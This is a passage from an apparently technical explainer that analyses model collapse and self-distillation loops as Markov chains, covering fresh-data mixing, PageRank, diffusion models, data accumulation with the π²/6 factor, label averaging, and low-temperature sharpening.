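With 10% fresh data, the loop still favours plain stories but keeps substantial amounts of all three types. With 1%, it has a unique fixed point, but most researchers would call it collapsed. To avoid this, the fresh-data share has to be large compared with the rate at which the loop loses the other stories, which is about 3% per round here.

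### The random restart in PageRank

Google's PageRank, which Sergey Brin and Larry Page described in 1998, uses the same technique. It ranks web pages by how often an imaginary surfer, who keeps clicking random links, would visit them. Some groups of pages link only to each other and would trap the surfer, so the link matrix alone may have many stationary distributions. PageRank therefore makes the surfer jump to a random page in about 15% of steps, which ensures there is only one stationary distribution.

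The match with PageRank is exact if we track the training mix m(t) = α p_data + (1 − α)p(t) instead of the model p(t). The mix obeys m(t+1) = α p_data + (1 − α)m(t)P, which is the PageRank equation with p_data as the distribution of the jumps. Google can compute the ranking by repeated multiplication because the error shrinks quickly. With 1 − α = 0.85, at most 0.85⁵⁰ ≈ 0.0003 of the initial error remains after 50 steps.

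A search engine keeps α fairly small so that its ranking reflects the links, but a model developer would like α to be large so that the limit reflects p_data. As α goes to zero, the limit approaches the long-run average of a loop that starts from the real data and never uses them again. In the chain where plain and fanciful stories are both absorbing, adding a tiny share of real data split (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) in each round gives a limit of about (0.75, 0, 0.25), even if the first model wrote only fanciful stories.

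### Diffusion models: the same smoothing in every round

The closest real case is a diffusion model, which generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. *Recursively Trained Diffusion Models* (Khelifa, Turner and Venkataramanan, 2026) studies a loop in which each model trains on a share α of real data and 1 − α of the previous model's samples. The sampler has to stop slightly early, at a time t₀ above zero, because the quantity the network estimates becomes unstable as the noise vanishes. Even a perfect network therefore leaves a little noise in its outputs.

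This leftover noise acts as a fixed linear rule. If x is a training example and z is standard Gaussian noise, stopping at time t returns

e^(−t/2) x + √(1 − e^(−t)) z.

The rule shrinks each example slightly and blurs it, without regard to how common the example is. It is the continuous counterpart of a stochastic matrix, with infinitely many possible outputs as states. Write U(t) for its effect on a distribution. Two applications with times s and t equal one with time s + t, so the powers of the rule are easy to compute, and the series for the fixed point becomes

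p* = α Σ (1 − α)ᵏ U((k+1)t₀) p_data, summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

The limit is a mixture of increasingly blurred copies of the real data. Khelifa and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the distance to this limit by at most κ = √(1 − α) × e^(−t₀/2). They use the Wasserstein-2 distance, the root-mean-square distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, which is why κ contains a square root. As α goes to zero the limit becomes pure noise, and as t₀ goes to zero it becomes the real distribution. For any fixed t₀ above zero, the limit differs from the real distribution whenever the fresh-data share α is below 1, unless the real distribution is itself standard Gaussian noise.

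Fine structure suffers most. Khelifa and colleagues describe a distribution by its coefficients on Hermite polynomials, which play the part of eigenvectors here. Low degrees capture the mean and the spread, while high degrees capture features such as tails and separate clusters. One round multiplies a coefficient of degree n by e^(−nt₀/2), and the limit multiplies it by

α e^(−nt₀/2) / (1 − (1 − α)e^(−nt₀/2)).

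With α = 0.1 and t₀ = 0.001, a coefficient of degree 2 keeps 99% of its size, one of degree 20 keeps 91%, and one of degree 200 keeps 49%. After a single round, the degree-200 coefficient would have kept 90%.

Separate clusters disappear in the same gradual way. For two equal peaks at −1 and 1, each with standard deviation 0.1, a blurred copy keeps both peaks while its total blurring time is below ln 1.99, or about 0.69. With t₀ = 0.001, copies keep both peaks for up to 688 rounds. With t₀ = 0.5, only the copy from the latest round has both.

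Khelifa and colleagues propose shrinking the stopping time each round. If it goes to zero, at any speed, the loop converges to the real distribution. If it levels off at a positive value, the loop converges to the same limit as if the stopping time had been fixed at that value. Fresh data make this possible because most of the training mix has gone through only the last few rounds, when the blurring was already weak. Without fresh data, a stopping time proportional to 1/t at round t would eventually turn everything into noise, because the sum of 1/t is infinite.

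Khelifa and colleagues illustrated this with a mixture of three Gaussians in two dimensions over 50 rounds. With t₀ fixed at 0.5, the error levelled off at the predicted value. It levelled off lower when t₀ fell to 0.2, and kept shrinking when t₀ fell to zero. These runs applied the formula without training a network, so they show only how fast the remedy works in theory. In practice, the quantity the network estimates can grow without bound as t₀ goes to zero, especially if the data have sharp edges or lie on a thin surface. For such data, they suggest stopping at a small positive time or reducing the fresh-data share along with t₀.

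They also trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, for eight rounds with t₀ = 0.001 and five values of α from 0.1 to 0.9. They measured each model's distance from an estimate of the predicted limit with the Fréchet inception distance, a standard measure of how much two sets of images differ. At α = 0.1, this distance fell from about 33 after the first round to about 5 after the eighth, and loops with more fresh data got close to the limit sooner. This supports the prediction that more fresh data speeds up convergence, but not the exact predicted rates, because the theorem uses a different distance.

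The photographs lost fine detail. At α = 0.1, about half of the high-frequency content had gone after eight rounds, while at α = 0.9 the loss stayed below 15%. Early stopping was not the cause, because the noise it leaves behind would have added high-frequency content. Khelifa and colleagues attribute the loss to the trained sampler, which smooths images a little in each round. A further theorem shows that if such errors are at most δ per round, the loop ends within δ/(1 − κ) of the ideal limit, which is 19δ for α = 0.1 and 1.5δ for α = 0.9. The CIFAR-10 loops therefore behaved as a loop with fresh data should, but the largest visible damage came from the sampler's smoothing, which the theory does not compute exactly.

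### A correct average and noisy models

So far we have assumed unlimited data in every round, so the output chain has described each model exactly. Borkar analyses the case with N samples per round, each drawn from the real source with probability α and otherwise from the current model. The next model copies its sample exactly. The expected distribution then follows the mixed recursion with the identity as P, and its only fixed point is p_data, so in the long run the models are right on average. But each model still differs from p_data by chance, and because it inherits part of its predecessor's error, successive models err in similar directions.

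Suppose an output has a real share of 5%, with N = 100 and α = 0.1. Sampling adds variance to its share in every round, while the pull towards p_data multiplies the old variance by 0.9². In the long run, these effects balance at a standard deviation of 4.9 percentage points around the mean of 5%, compared with 2.2 points for 100 real samples. The output is missing from the sample in roughly 13% of rounds, but fresh data bring it back later.

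The synthetic data still help in this loop because they carry some information from earlier real samples. Training each model only on that round's ten or so real samples would give about twice the variance. For large N, the loop's variance is about 1/(1 − (1 − α)²) times that of N real samples, so larger datasets reduce the noise as usual.

The overlap argument from the section on matrix powers proves that the model chain has only one stationary distribution, which Borkar does not prove. Whatever the current model is, all N samples come from the real source with probability αᴺ, so any two rows of the matrix overlap by at least αᴺ. With N = 100 and α = 0.1, this lower bound is 10⁻¹⁰⁰, which is enough to prove uniqueness but gives a bound on convergence speed that is too pessimistic to be useful.

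*Lost in Retraining* (2025) studies the exponential family, a broad class of models that includes the Gaussian, and finds that either external data or a prior on the parameters may prevent collapse. In ordinary learning, a prior hardly matters once the dataset is large, but in a retraining loop it acts in every round, as it does for the Bayesian learners.

### Keeping old data: the Pólya urn

An accumulation loop needs no new real data. Suppose the pool starts with 100 real outputs, 5 of them of a rare type, and the model generates each type with probability equal to its share of the pool. The developer adds each generated output to the pool and retrains the model before generating the next. This is the Pólya urn, a classical model of self-reinforcement in which one draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour.

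The rare type's share is a martingale, as it is under replacement, so its expected value stays at 5%. But each new output changes the share less than the one before, because the pool keeps growing. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) gives the exact limit for an urn that starts with w white and b black balls and gains Δ balls per draw. The white share converges to a random value with the Beta distribution B(w/Δ, b/Δ). For B(5, 95), the mean is 5% and the standard deviation is about 2.2 percentage points.

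The rare type's final share thus differs from run to run but is never zero. It is below 1% in about 0.3% of runs and above 10% in about 2.5%. A replacement loop with the same start loses the rare type in 95% of runs and produces only the rare type in the other 5%. The average final share is 5% in both loops.

If the model generates 100 outputs before each retraining, the standard deviation of the final share falls to 1.7 points. The dataset added in round k makes up 1/k of the pool, so its sampling error enters the pool's share with weight 1/k. If the variance of a real sample of 100 is one unit, this error adds 1/k² units. The original real sample contributes one unit, so the total variance around the true share is 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … units, which converges to π²/6, or about 1.645.

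### The factor π²/6

Gerstgrasser and colleagues first derived this factor for accumulation in linear regression. Each round adds T data points with d input variables and noise variance σ², and the labels after the first round come from the latest fitted model. The expected test error of the n-th model, not counting the unavoidable noise, is then

σ²d/(T − d − 1) × (1 + 1/4 + … + 1/n²).

Earlier work had found that the sum in brackets is n under replacement. If the developer instead replaces the data with a purely synthetic set that grows as fast as the accumulated pool would, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n, which grows without bound but only logarithmically. This matches the TinyStories control, in which a growing synthetic dataset slowed the rise in error but did not stop it.

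Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, extend the result to a large family of models, including logistic regression. They show that as the datasets grow, every loop in this family behaves like the same Gaussian process, so researchers can compare training recipes by simulating that process. Under accumulation, the final model is never worse than one trained on about 61% of the original real data. Under replacement, that share falls to 1/n after n rounds.

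They could not solve the accumulate-subsample case, here with samples the size of the original dataset. The error appeared to level off in their 100-round simulation, but they left open whether it converges or slowly diverges. For an estimated mean, in the limit of large datasets, a direct calculation shows that it converges to π²/2 − 2, or about 2.93. Subsampling adds a second source of error to each batch, but each batch still has a weight of 1/k in the pool, so the sum stays finite.

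| Models trained so far | Replace | Replace with a growing synthetic set | Accumulate-subsample | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.9 | 2.6 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 1.63 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.5 | 2.9 | 1.64 |

The entries are squared errors relative to the first model. None is below 1, because the synthetic data contain no information that the real data lack. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) argues on this basis that plain accumulation gives synthetic data too much influence, and proposes weighting real and synthetic data differently. That requires telling them apart. Dey and Donoho regard equal weighting as the pessimistic case, in which nobody can distinguish real data from synthetic.

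### Accumulation slows bias but does not stop it

The factor π²/6 covers only sampling noise. Dey and Donoho assume that the true distribution belongs to the family of models and that the estimates centre on the truth as the data grow. If generating and training also have a systematic bias, the pool's distribution changes by a step of size 1/(t+1) in the direction of the bias:

m(t+1) = m(t) + (m(t)P − m(t))/(t+1).

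An error component with eigenvalue λ then shrinks roughly like t^−(1−λ) instead of λᵗ. The pool still moves to a stationary distribution of P, only far more slowly. In the example with an absorbing plain state, the plain share develops as follows from a start of (0.25, 0.5, 0.25):

| Rounds | Plain share, replacement | Plain share, accumulation |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46% | 30% |
| 100 | 96% | 35% |
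| 1,000 | 100% | 39% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 51% |

With accumulation alone, the pool's share of every story type except plain would shrink toward zero, but no one will ever run the loop long enough to see it. If the developer also makes a constant share α of every new batch real, the pool converges to the same training mix as in the loop that adds fresh data without keeping old data. For α = 0.1, that mix is (0.41, 0.37, 0.22).

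The image experiments of Gerstgrasser and colleagues are consistent with this. They trained variational autoencoders, an older type of image generator, on 200,000 photographs of faces. Under replacement, the outputs soon shrank to a single kind of face. Under accumulation, the error still rose in every round, but much more slowly than under replacement, and the faces lost details such as glasses and accessories. A slow decline is expected because these generators have a bias that tends to blur their outputs. With a diffusion model for the shapes of drug molecules, accumulation kept the error roughly constant over eight rounds, while replacement raised it sharply in the first synthetic round and little after that.

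Dey and Donoho saw a mild version of the same decline when they fitted classifiers to image features in repeated rounds. The test loss rose under accumulation too, but more slowly than under replacement. The dataset was too large for standard exact software, so fitting errors may have contributed.

### Is replacement a realistic assumption?

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the most alarming forecasts of model collapse depend on replacing old data in each round, as the papers that first raised the alarm assumed. At leading AI companies, they say, computing power and datasets grow, filtering improves, and synthetic text accumulates next to human text, although the human share falls. Meta, for example, trained its successive Llama models on 1.4, 2 and 15 trillion tokens. After weighting each study by how well it matches these conditions, they conclude that error on real data will neither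 diverge nor rise catastrophically. They add that a constant share of real data is sufficient but not necessary to prevent divergence, since under accumulation the error stays bounded even as the original data's share goes to zero.

Schaeffer and colleagues also estimate that, in the unbiased chain of counts, total collapse takes a number of rounds proportional to the size of the dataset times the entropy of the starting distribution. They conclude that with about a quadrillion tokens of public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing anything. The entropy factor seems wrong for distributions with many outputs. If we trace every output back to the one it copied, a dataset of n outputs descends from a single original after about 2n rounds on average, however many types there were at the start. Their conclusion still holds, because 2n is about two quadrillion rounds. But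 total collapse is the slowest kind of loss, and by the previous section's survival formula, rare words vanish within a few rounds. Schaeffer and colleagues accept this, and expect rare data to disappear to an unknown extent.

Several papers dispute how much accumulation helps. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) proves that in regression, mixing real and synthetic data generally leaves a lasting penalty unless the synthetic share goes to zero. It counts any data whose distribution deviates from the real one as synthetic, so the penalty reflects a bias that more data of the same kind cannot remove. It also defines collapse more strictly, comparing the model with one trained on real data, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues mainly ask whether the error diverges. Both results can hold, because the error may stay bounded and still be worse than it would have been without synthetic data.

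*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data avoids collapse under maximum-likelihood fitting if the family of models is sufficiently well-behaved. It also constructs families that collapse severely even though the developer keeps all the data. The error therefore stays bounded only for certain models, and nobody has shown that large neural networks are among them.

Ott raises an objection that applies to both sides. If a new model is worse than its predecessor, few people will adopt it, so its outputs will not fill the web. The theory assumes that developers release every model, however bad. Ott's objection supports Schaeffer and colleagues when standard tests detect the damage. It gives little reassurance about rare words or minority dialects, because a model can lose them and still score better than its predecessor.

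Schaeffer and colleagues are right that replacement misdescribes training on web data, because developers already hold large collections of text from before the spread of language models and can reuse them in every round. But replacement is a fair description of some deliberate loops, such as repeated fine-tuning on a model's latest outputs, and the evidence for accumulation is strongest where the generator copies its data without bias. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions may change, and that too much caution may do less harm than a web full of poor synthetic text. The most important of these changes is the falling human share of new text. In February 2024, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman put the output of the company's models at about 100 billion words a day, roughly a thousandth of what people produce. If the human share stabilises, the mixed recursion gives the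 limit, but if it keeps falling towards zero, the limit depends on the bias of the generators.

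## Self-distillation on a fixed dataset: repeated averaging of labels

Self-distillation usually passes on only soft labels for the same inputs, so no sampling noise enters the loop and no input can disappear from it. If every new label is a fixed linear combination of the old ones, t rounds multiply the table of labels by Aᵗ, as in the example of the two cat pictures. Row i of Aᵗ gives the weight of each original label in the prediction for input i after t rounds. The loop's limit depends on whether A is a stochastic matrix, which depends on how the model fits its labels.

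### Smoothers whose weights sum to one

Suppose the model predicts by averaging the labels of similar inputs. Let w(i, j) be the similarity of inputs i and j, which is nonnegative and symmetric, and let d(i) be the sum of row i of w. The averaging weights A(i, j) = w(i, j)/d(i) form a stochastic matrix, which statisticians call a row-normalised smoother. Label propagation, which spreads labels over a graph whose edges join similar examples, uses the same matrix.

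If the graph is connected and every example counts as similar to itself, the convergence theorem implies that all rows of Aᵗ approach the stationary distribution π. Every example then ends up with the same label, the π-weighted average of the original labels. The entries of π are proportional to d(i) because d(i)A(i, j) = w(i, j) is symmetric in i and j, so examples with many close neighbours count most. If the graph has separate groups, each group is a closed class and keeps its own average.

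Self-distillation helps before the labels reach that limit. Suppose six points form two clusters of three. Each point's new label is a weighted average of the old labels, with weight 0.52 on its own, 0.22 on each of its two cluster mates' and 0.04 split evenly over the three points in the other cluster. The correct labels are +1 in the first cluster and −1 in the second, but one point in the first cluster is mislabeled −1. The predicted class is the sign of the label.

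| Round | Mislabelled point | Its two cluster mates | Second cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | −0.12 | 0.48 | −0.95 |
| 2 | 0.11 | 0.29 | −0.90 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.20 | −0.85 |
| 8 | 0.009 | 0.009 | −0.68 |
| 9 | −0.019 | −0.019 | −0.65 |
| 50 | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.34 |

The error is gone from round 2 to round 8, and from round 9 the whole first cluster has the wrong sign. The eigenvalues explain both changes. The matrix leaves a constant label unchanged, multiplies the difference between the clusters by 0.92 and multiplies differences within a cluster by 0.3. After t rounds the mislabelled point therefore has the label

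−1/3 + (2/3) × 0.92ᵗ − (4/3) × 0.3ᵗ.

The last term comes from the original mistake and fades within a few rounds. The middle term holds the information about the clusters and fades slowly. Once it falls below 1/3, the overall average determines the sign of every label, and that average is negative because four of the six original labels are −1.

The late failure depends on the imbalance. If one label in the second cluster were also wrong, the overall average would be zero, and the mislabelled points would have the correct sign from round 2 onwards, although all labels would still shrink towards zero. Even in the unbalanced example, the first cluster always has higher labels than the second, so a threshold halfway between the two clusters' labels would classify all six points correctly from round 2 onwards.

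### Kernel ridge regression and the zero function

Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, analysed a loop in which no direction survives. They study regression that balances the squared error on K training points against a penalty for rough functions. With penalty strength c, the fitted values at the training inputs are

G(G + cI)⁻¹y,

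where y is the vector of labels and G is a K-by-K matrix of similarities between the inputs, which follows from the choice of penalty. If y points along an eigenvector of G with eigenvalue d, the fit multiplies it by d/(c + d). Any other y is a sum of such directions, so each round multiplies every direction of the labels by its own number below one.

With c = 0.1, the component along a direction with eigenvalue d = 1 keeps 91% of its size per round, and one with d = 0.1 keeps 50%. After five rounds, they keep 62% and 3%. Smooth patterns usually have large eigenvalues, and much of the noise lies in directions with small ones, so a few rounds remove more noise than signal. Over many rounds, even the component with the largest eigenvalue shrinks, and the fitted function goes to zero.

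A single fit with a stronger penalty cannot do the same. For very large c the factors are close to d/c, so the first direction's factor is at most 10 times the second's. After five rounds of distillation, it is already 20 times as large.

Like the least-squares matrix, a ridge smoother is generally not stochastic, because its entries can be negative and its rows need not sum to one. For example, ridge regression through the origin with inputs 1 and −1 and a penalty of 1 has the rows (1/3, −1/3) and (−1/3, 1/3). If the entries are non-negative and every row sums to at most one, we can treat the loop as a Markov chain by adding an absorbing state with label zero that receives each row's missing weight. With repeated distillation, all the weight ends up in that state.

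Labels that shrink to zero make regression predictions wrong, but they don't affect classification by sign if they all shrink by the same factor. If every row in the six-point example summed to 0.9 instead of 1, with the weights in the same proportions, each label after t rounds would be 0.9ᵗ times the value in the table. The signs would match those in the table, so the first cluster would still flip in round 9.

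Mobahi and colleagues let c change between rounds. In each round, they find the smoothest function whose mean squared error on the current labels is at most a tolerance ε, and set c to the value that achieves this. As the labels shrink, the same tolerance allows a larger relative error, so c tends to rise. The loop therefore multiplies the labels by a different matrix in each round. These matrices share their eigenvectors, so the factors along each eigenvector multiply, but the product is not a power of a single matrix.

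The tolerance also makes the collapse sudden. When the mean square of the labels falls to ε, the zero function fits them within the tolerance, and every later round returns it. With a fixed c, the labels would only approach zero.

The paper proves that the loop runs for at least (‖y‖/√(Kε) − 1)/κ rounds before it collapses, where ‖y‖ is the length of the label vector and κ is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue of G. This bound can be less than one round even when ε is small. The triangle inequality gives a better bound, without the division by κ, because each round moves the label vector by exactly √(Kε) and so shortens it by at most that much. In the paper's example of 11 noisy points on a sine curve with ε = 0.04, the better bound is about four fits for typical noise, and the loop did collapse after four.

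The paper also tests neural networks, to which the theory applies only approximately. Mobahi and colleagues trained two types of image classifier on the CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 photographs and distilled them for more than ten rounds, with ten runs per setting. Accuracy on the original training labels fell over the rounds, while accuracy on new images first rose and then fell. They also trained fresh models and stopped when the training loss matched that of the distilled models. The test accuracies differed, so self-distillation has a different effect from early stopping.

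### Classes as blocks of the matrix

Classifiers usually turn their raw scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which is not linear. *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) recovers a matrix by using a linear approximation to softmax. For K classes and small scores v that sum to zero, the softmax probability of class k is close to (1 + v_k)/K. The scores are small if each student's outputs differ little, on average, from its teacher's. In the paper's tests, the approximation error became negligible with more than about 10,000 training examples.

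They train only the last layer of the network, on features that stay fixed. Each class has n examples, and two examples have similarity c if they truly belong to the same class and a smaller similarity d if they do not. In round t, the output for an example is then a mixture of three labels:

- its given label, which may be wrong, with weight pᵗ
- the average given label of its true class, with weight qᵗ − pᵗ
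- the uniform label, which gives every class probability 1/K, with weight 1 − qᵗ

Here p < q < r < 1 are eigenvalues of the averaging matrix. Differences within classes have eigenvalue p, the K − 1 directions that separate the classes have eigenvalue q, and the direction that treats all examples alike has eigenvalue r. In one of the paper's settings, with ten classes of 100 examples, p is 0.49, q is 0.66 and r is 0.92. After five rounds, their powers are 0.03, 0.13 and 0.67, so clearly more remains of the differences between classes than of the differences within them. After 15 rounds, the power of r is 0.30 and that of q is 0.002.

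The entries of this matrix are non-negative, but each row sums to r, so the matrix is not stochastic. Assigning the missing weight 1 − r to the uniform label makes that label an absorbing state, as the label zero was for ridge regression, and all predictions converge to it.

In Jeong and Chung's exact model, a corrected example stays correct in every later round, although its margin vanishes. The uniform label adds the same amount to every class, and so does the direction with eigenvalue r, because they assume that the given labels are balanced. Neither changes which class has the highest probability. Their formula therefore doesn't support their conclusion that accuracy falls after many rounds because a single direction dominates.

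Under their noise condition, the round-t model classifies every example correctly if, in each class, the share of correct labels exceeds the share of every wrong label by more than 1/((q/p)ᵗ − 1). Suppose 80% of the labels are wrong and spread evenly over the nine other classes. The correct label then has a 20% share and each wrong label 8.9%, so with the values of p and q above, the condition holds from round 8. In that round, the model gives a mislabeled example's true class a probability only 0.0002 higher than that of its given label, and the gap never exceeds 0.001 in later rounds. Slight training errors or a slight imbalance could reverse such a small gap, which is probably why real accuracy falls.

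The experiments on real images used pretrained feature extractors and replaced at least 70% of the labels with wrong ones. Under symmetric noise every wrong class is equally likely, while under asymmetric noise one wrong class is twice as likely as each of the others. The table shows test accuracy in per cent, where round 1 is the model trained directly on the noisy labels.

| Data and noise | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 4 | One round on the top two classes |
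|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 70% symmetric | 68.1 | 70.8 | 70.7 | 69.6 |
| CIFAR-10, 85% symmetric | 30.7 | 32.1 | 32.3 | 38.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 85% asymmetric | 24.4 | 22.0 | 21.9 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-100, 70% symmetric | 51.2 | 52.9 | 52.7 | 52.0 |
| CIFAR-100, 85% symmetric | 35.3 | 38.3 | 38.4 | 42.2 |

With symmetric noise, the first distilled student gains between one and three points, and later rounds add almost nothing. The theory predicts 100% accuracy after enough rounds, but it assumes that similarity depends only on class. In the CIFAR-100 features, the average similarity was 0.54 between examples of the same class and 0.45 between examples of different classes, with standard deviations above 0.1, so averaging with these features mixes the classes. The drop in accuracy under 85% asymmetric noise agrees with the theory, because 15% of a class's labels are correct and 17% are the most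 common wrong class, so averaging favours the wrong class. Four rounds are too few to test the predicted late decline.

The last column shows a variant in which the student trains on the teacher's two most probable classes, each with probability one half. It does best when noise is heaviest. In the revised version of their paper, *Rethinking Self-Distillation* (2025), Jeong and Chung present it as a replacement for many rounds that takes less computation. Choosing the top two classes is not a linear operation, so no fixed matrix describes this student. In *The Effect of Optimal Self-Distillation in Noisy Gaussian Mixture Model* (2025), Takanami, Takahashi and Sakata also attribute most of the benefit in their linear classifier to hard labels, and advise limiting the number of stages.

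### Returning the original labels in each round

Label propagation usually starts with a few known labels and resets them after every round. The known examples are then absorbing states, and the label of every other example converges to an average of the known labels, weighted by the probability that a random walk from that example reaches each known example first. For a row of points with the labels 0 and 1 at its ends, this gives the gambler's probabilities from the section on matrix powers. Resetting the known labels prevents repeated averaging from erasing them, but it also preserves any errors in them.

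A student can instead train on a mixture, with weight ξ on the previous model's predictions and 1 − ξ on the original labels. The component of the labels along an eigenvector with eigenvalue a then converges to (1 − ξ)a/(1 − ξa) times its original size. With ξ = 0.7 in the six-point example, the prediction for the mislabelled point has the correct sign from round 2 and settles at 0.03. With ξ = 0.9, the original labels have too little weight to prevent the late failure, and the prediction settles at −0.03.

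*Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (Pareek, Du and Oh, 2024) studies linear regression with a ridge penalty and allows a different ξ in every round, including values below 0 and above 1. The final model is a weighted sum of powers of the smoother, so each extra round adds a coefficient to choose. If the data has r directions with distinct eigenvalues, r rounds are enough to set the multiplier of each direction separately. The best multiplier for a direction is its signal divided by the sum of its signal and noise.

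If the true signal lies along a single direction, this removes the noise in all the others. The excess error, meaning the error beyond the unavoidable noise in the labels, can then be smaller by a factor of order r than with the best ridge regression or a single round of distillation. There is no gain if all eigenvalues are equal, because every power of the smoother scales all directions equally. There is also no gain if the signal is equally strong in every direction, because ridge regression already has the best multipliers.

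Results on real data were mixed. On an air-quality dataset, one round reduced the squared error on new examples only from 2.01 to 1.99, while two rounds reduced it to 1.06. On a dataset of household energy use, distillation did not help. The second round on the air-quality data was far from averaging, because its ξ was −16.2, which made its targets 17.2 times the measured values minus 16.2 times the previous predictions.

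A negative ξ makes sense if the teacher's penalty was too strong, because a positive ξ would shrink the predictions further. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, prove that the best ξ is negative exactly when a slightly weaker penalty would have improved the teacher. The student with the best ξ always has lower error than its teacher, except at penalties where the derivative of the teacher's error with respect to the penalty is zero. If every round uses its best ξ, the error never rises from one round to the next.

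*Self-Distillation is Optimal Among Spectral Shrinkage Estimators* (2026) considers data that vary much more along a few directions, called spikes, than along the rest. It shows that as many rounds as there are spikes are enough to reach the best possible set of multipliers, and that fewer rounds in general are not. The optimal procedure is again not a form of averaging, because some of its ridge penalties are negative. These results do not contradict the collapse that Mobahi and colleagues found, since the loop they studied never returns to the original labels.

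### Language models that train on their own answers

Some language-model loops use the same inputs in every round, as the theory assumes. *CSRM-LLM* (2025) describes a model that classifies a product as an exact match for a search query, a substitute, or irrelevant. In each round, the latest model gives every training example a soft label over these three classes, and the next model trains on a mixture of the soft labels and the human ones. This mixing corresponds to ξ, although the model is a neural network and does not average labels by a fixed rule.

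More often, the model also writes the text it trains on. Even if the questions stay the same, the answers change every round, so a table of labels for fixed inputs no longer describes the loop. Recent methods also add information that an averaging loop lacks. In *Self-Distillation Zero* (2026), the teacher sees the student's first attempt at a problem and whether it was correct. With a fixed teacher, progress on mathematics problems levelled off after about 400 training steps. Replacing the teacher with the improved student and continuing training added at least three percentage points.

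Other methods change the rule between rounds. *LoOPSD* (2026) builds each teacher by repeating a block of the current model's layers, distils it into an ordinary model and then searches for a new block to repeat. It stops when a validation test finds no useful repetition or after a set number of rounds. *On-Policy Self-Training* (2026) uses a running average of the student's parameters as the teacher, and the teacher also writes and checks new problems. Because the procedure discards problems it has used before, its sequence of models is memoryless only if the state includes the student, the teacher and the list of earlier problems.

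In *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026), a strict automatic test keeps only generated programs that launch cleanly. Over three rounds, the pass rate on unseen types of task rose from 8.8% to 42.2%. The test adds outside information in every round, so this loop can improve for reasons unrelated to averaging.

Accuracy can also stay high while answers become less varied. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) studies a teacher that is given a correct sample answer when it scores the student's answers. Its theoretical analysis shows that this setup can widen existing differences in probability between equally correct answers. In tests on path-finding and science questions, average accuracy matched or exceeded that of reinforcement learning, but the answers were less diverse, and generating more of them hardly raised the chance of getting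 a correct one. A fixed output matrix does not describe a rule that favours answers because they are already common, such as squaring the shares of A and B.

The way a model generates text can also break linearity. *Sampler Drift and Learning Error in Self-Distilled Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Han, 2026) studies models that fill in several words at once and choose them independently of each other. Suppose a model has learned to write two symbols, 00 half of the time and 11 the other half. If it fills in both symbols at once, it also produces 01 and 10, each a quarter of the time. A model that always writes 00 reproduces itself exactly, and so does one that always writes 11, so a stochastic matrix on the four outputs would have to preserve the half-and-half mixture too. This sampler does not preserve it, so no such matrix can describe the sampler.

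When the symbols are nearly independent, however, each round multiplies the remaining dependence by an almost constant factor. Han tested this with small networks that wrote sequences of 12 symbols, two at a time in random order. Two given symbols land in the same step with probability 1/11, so about (10/11)⁴, or 68%, of the dependence between neighbours should remain after four rounds, and the networks did keep 68%. When the sampler instead filled in the two positions where the model was most confident, the dependence should, according to the theory, have stopped falling after one round, with 67% left. In the trained networks it kept falling, to 41% after four rounds.

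Han then ran four rounds with two models, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B. In each round, the current model answered 2,000 school math questions and the next model trained on those answers. With the sampling rule used in practice, accuracy fell from 61% to 50% for LLaDA and from 42% to 30% for Dream, and the answers became more alike. Keeping only correct answers prevented the fall in LLaDA's accuracy, but its answers became even more alike.

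Random order suits the theory better but gives poor answers. With it, the average position of the first end-of-answer mark moved from 199 to 47 for LLaDA and from 170 to 53 for Dream. The mark still moved earlier when half of LLaDA's training data consisted of answers that the original model had written one word at a time. Han split the first round's shift into two parts. The sampler moved the mark 48 positions earlier for LLaDA and 26 for Dream, and errors in training moved it another 52 and 24. Each split comes from a single training run, and the cause of the training errors is unknown.

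## Sharpening: low-temperature sampling and hard labels

A stochastic matrix moves the same fraction of an output's probability in every round, however common that output is. Sampling at a low temperature breaks this rule because it favours whatever is already common. If a model gives output i the probability pᵢ, a program that samples from it at temperature T generates i with probability

pᵢ^(1/T) / Σ pⱼ^(1/T), summed over all outputs j.

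If the next model reproduces the distribution of its training data exactly, this formula is also one round of a replacement loop.

The denominator cancels in the ratio of two outputs' probabilities, so each round multiplies the logarithm of their odds by 1/T. At T = 0.7, a 60/40 split between A and B becomes 64/36 after one round, 70/30 after two and 92/8 after five. After ten rounds, B's probability is less than one in a million. From a start of 40/60, A shrinks just as fast, so the output that starts ahead takes over.

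No fixed stochastic matrix over outputs can do this, as the first section showed for the squaring rule, which is this formula at T = 0.5. You can test for this, including in experiments, by measuring the distance between two loops. A stochastic matrix never increases total variation distance, but sharpening at T = 0.7 moves two loops that start at 51/49 and 49/51 from 0.02 apart to 0.61 apart in ten rounds.

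With more than two outputs, the probability of the most likely one approaches 1, but the others need not decline steadily. If the probabilities start at (0.40, 0.35, 0.25), the second rises to 0.355 in two rounds, then falls below 0.01 by round ten.

Language models sharpen each next-token distribution separately, which can give a different result from sharpening the distribution over whole texts. Suppose 30% of texts are AX, 30% are AY and 40% are BZ. Sharpening whole texts would leave only BZ, the most probable text. Sharpening token by token removes B at the first token, because 60% of texts begin with A, and leaves AX and AY with probability one half each.

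### Language models near T = 1

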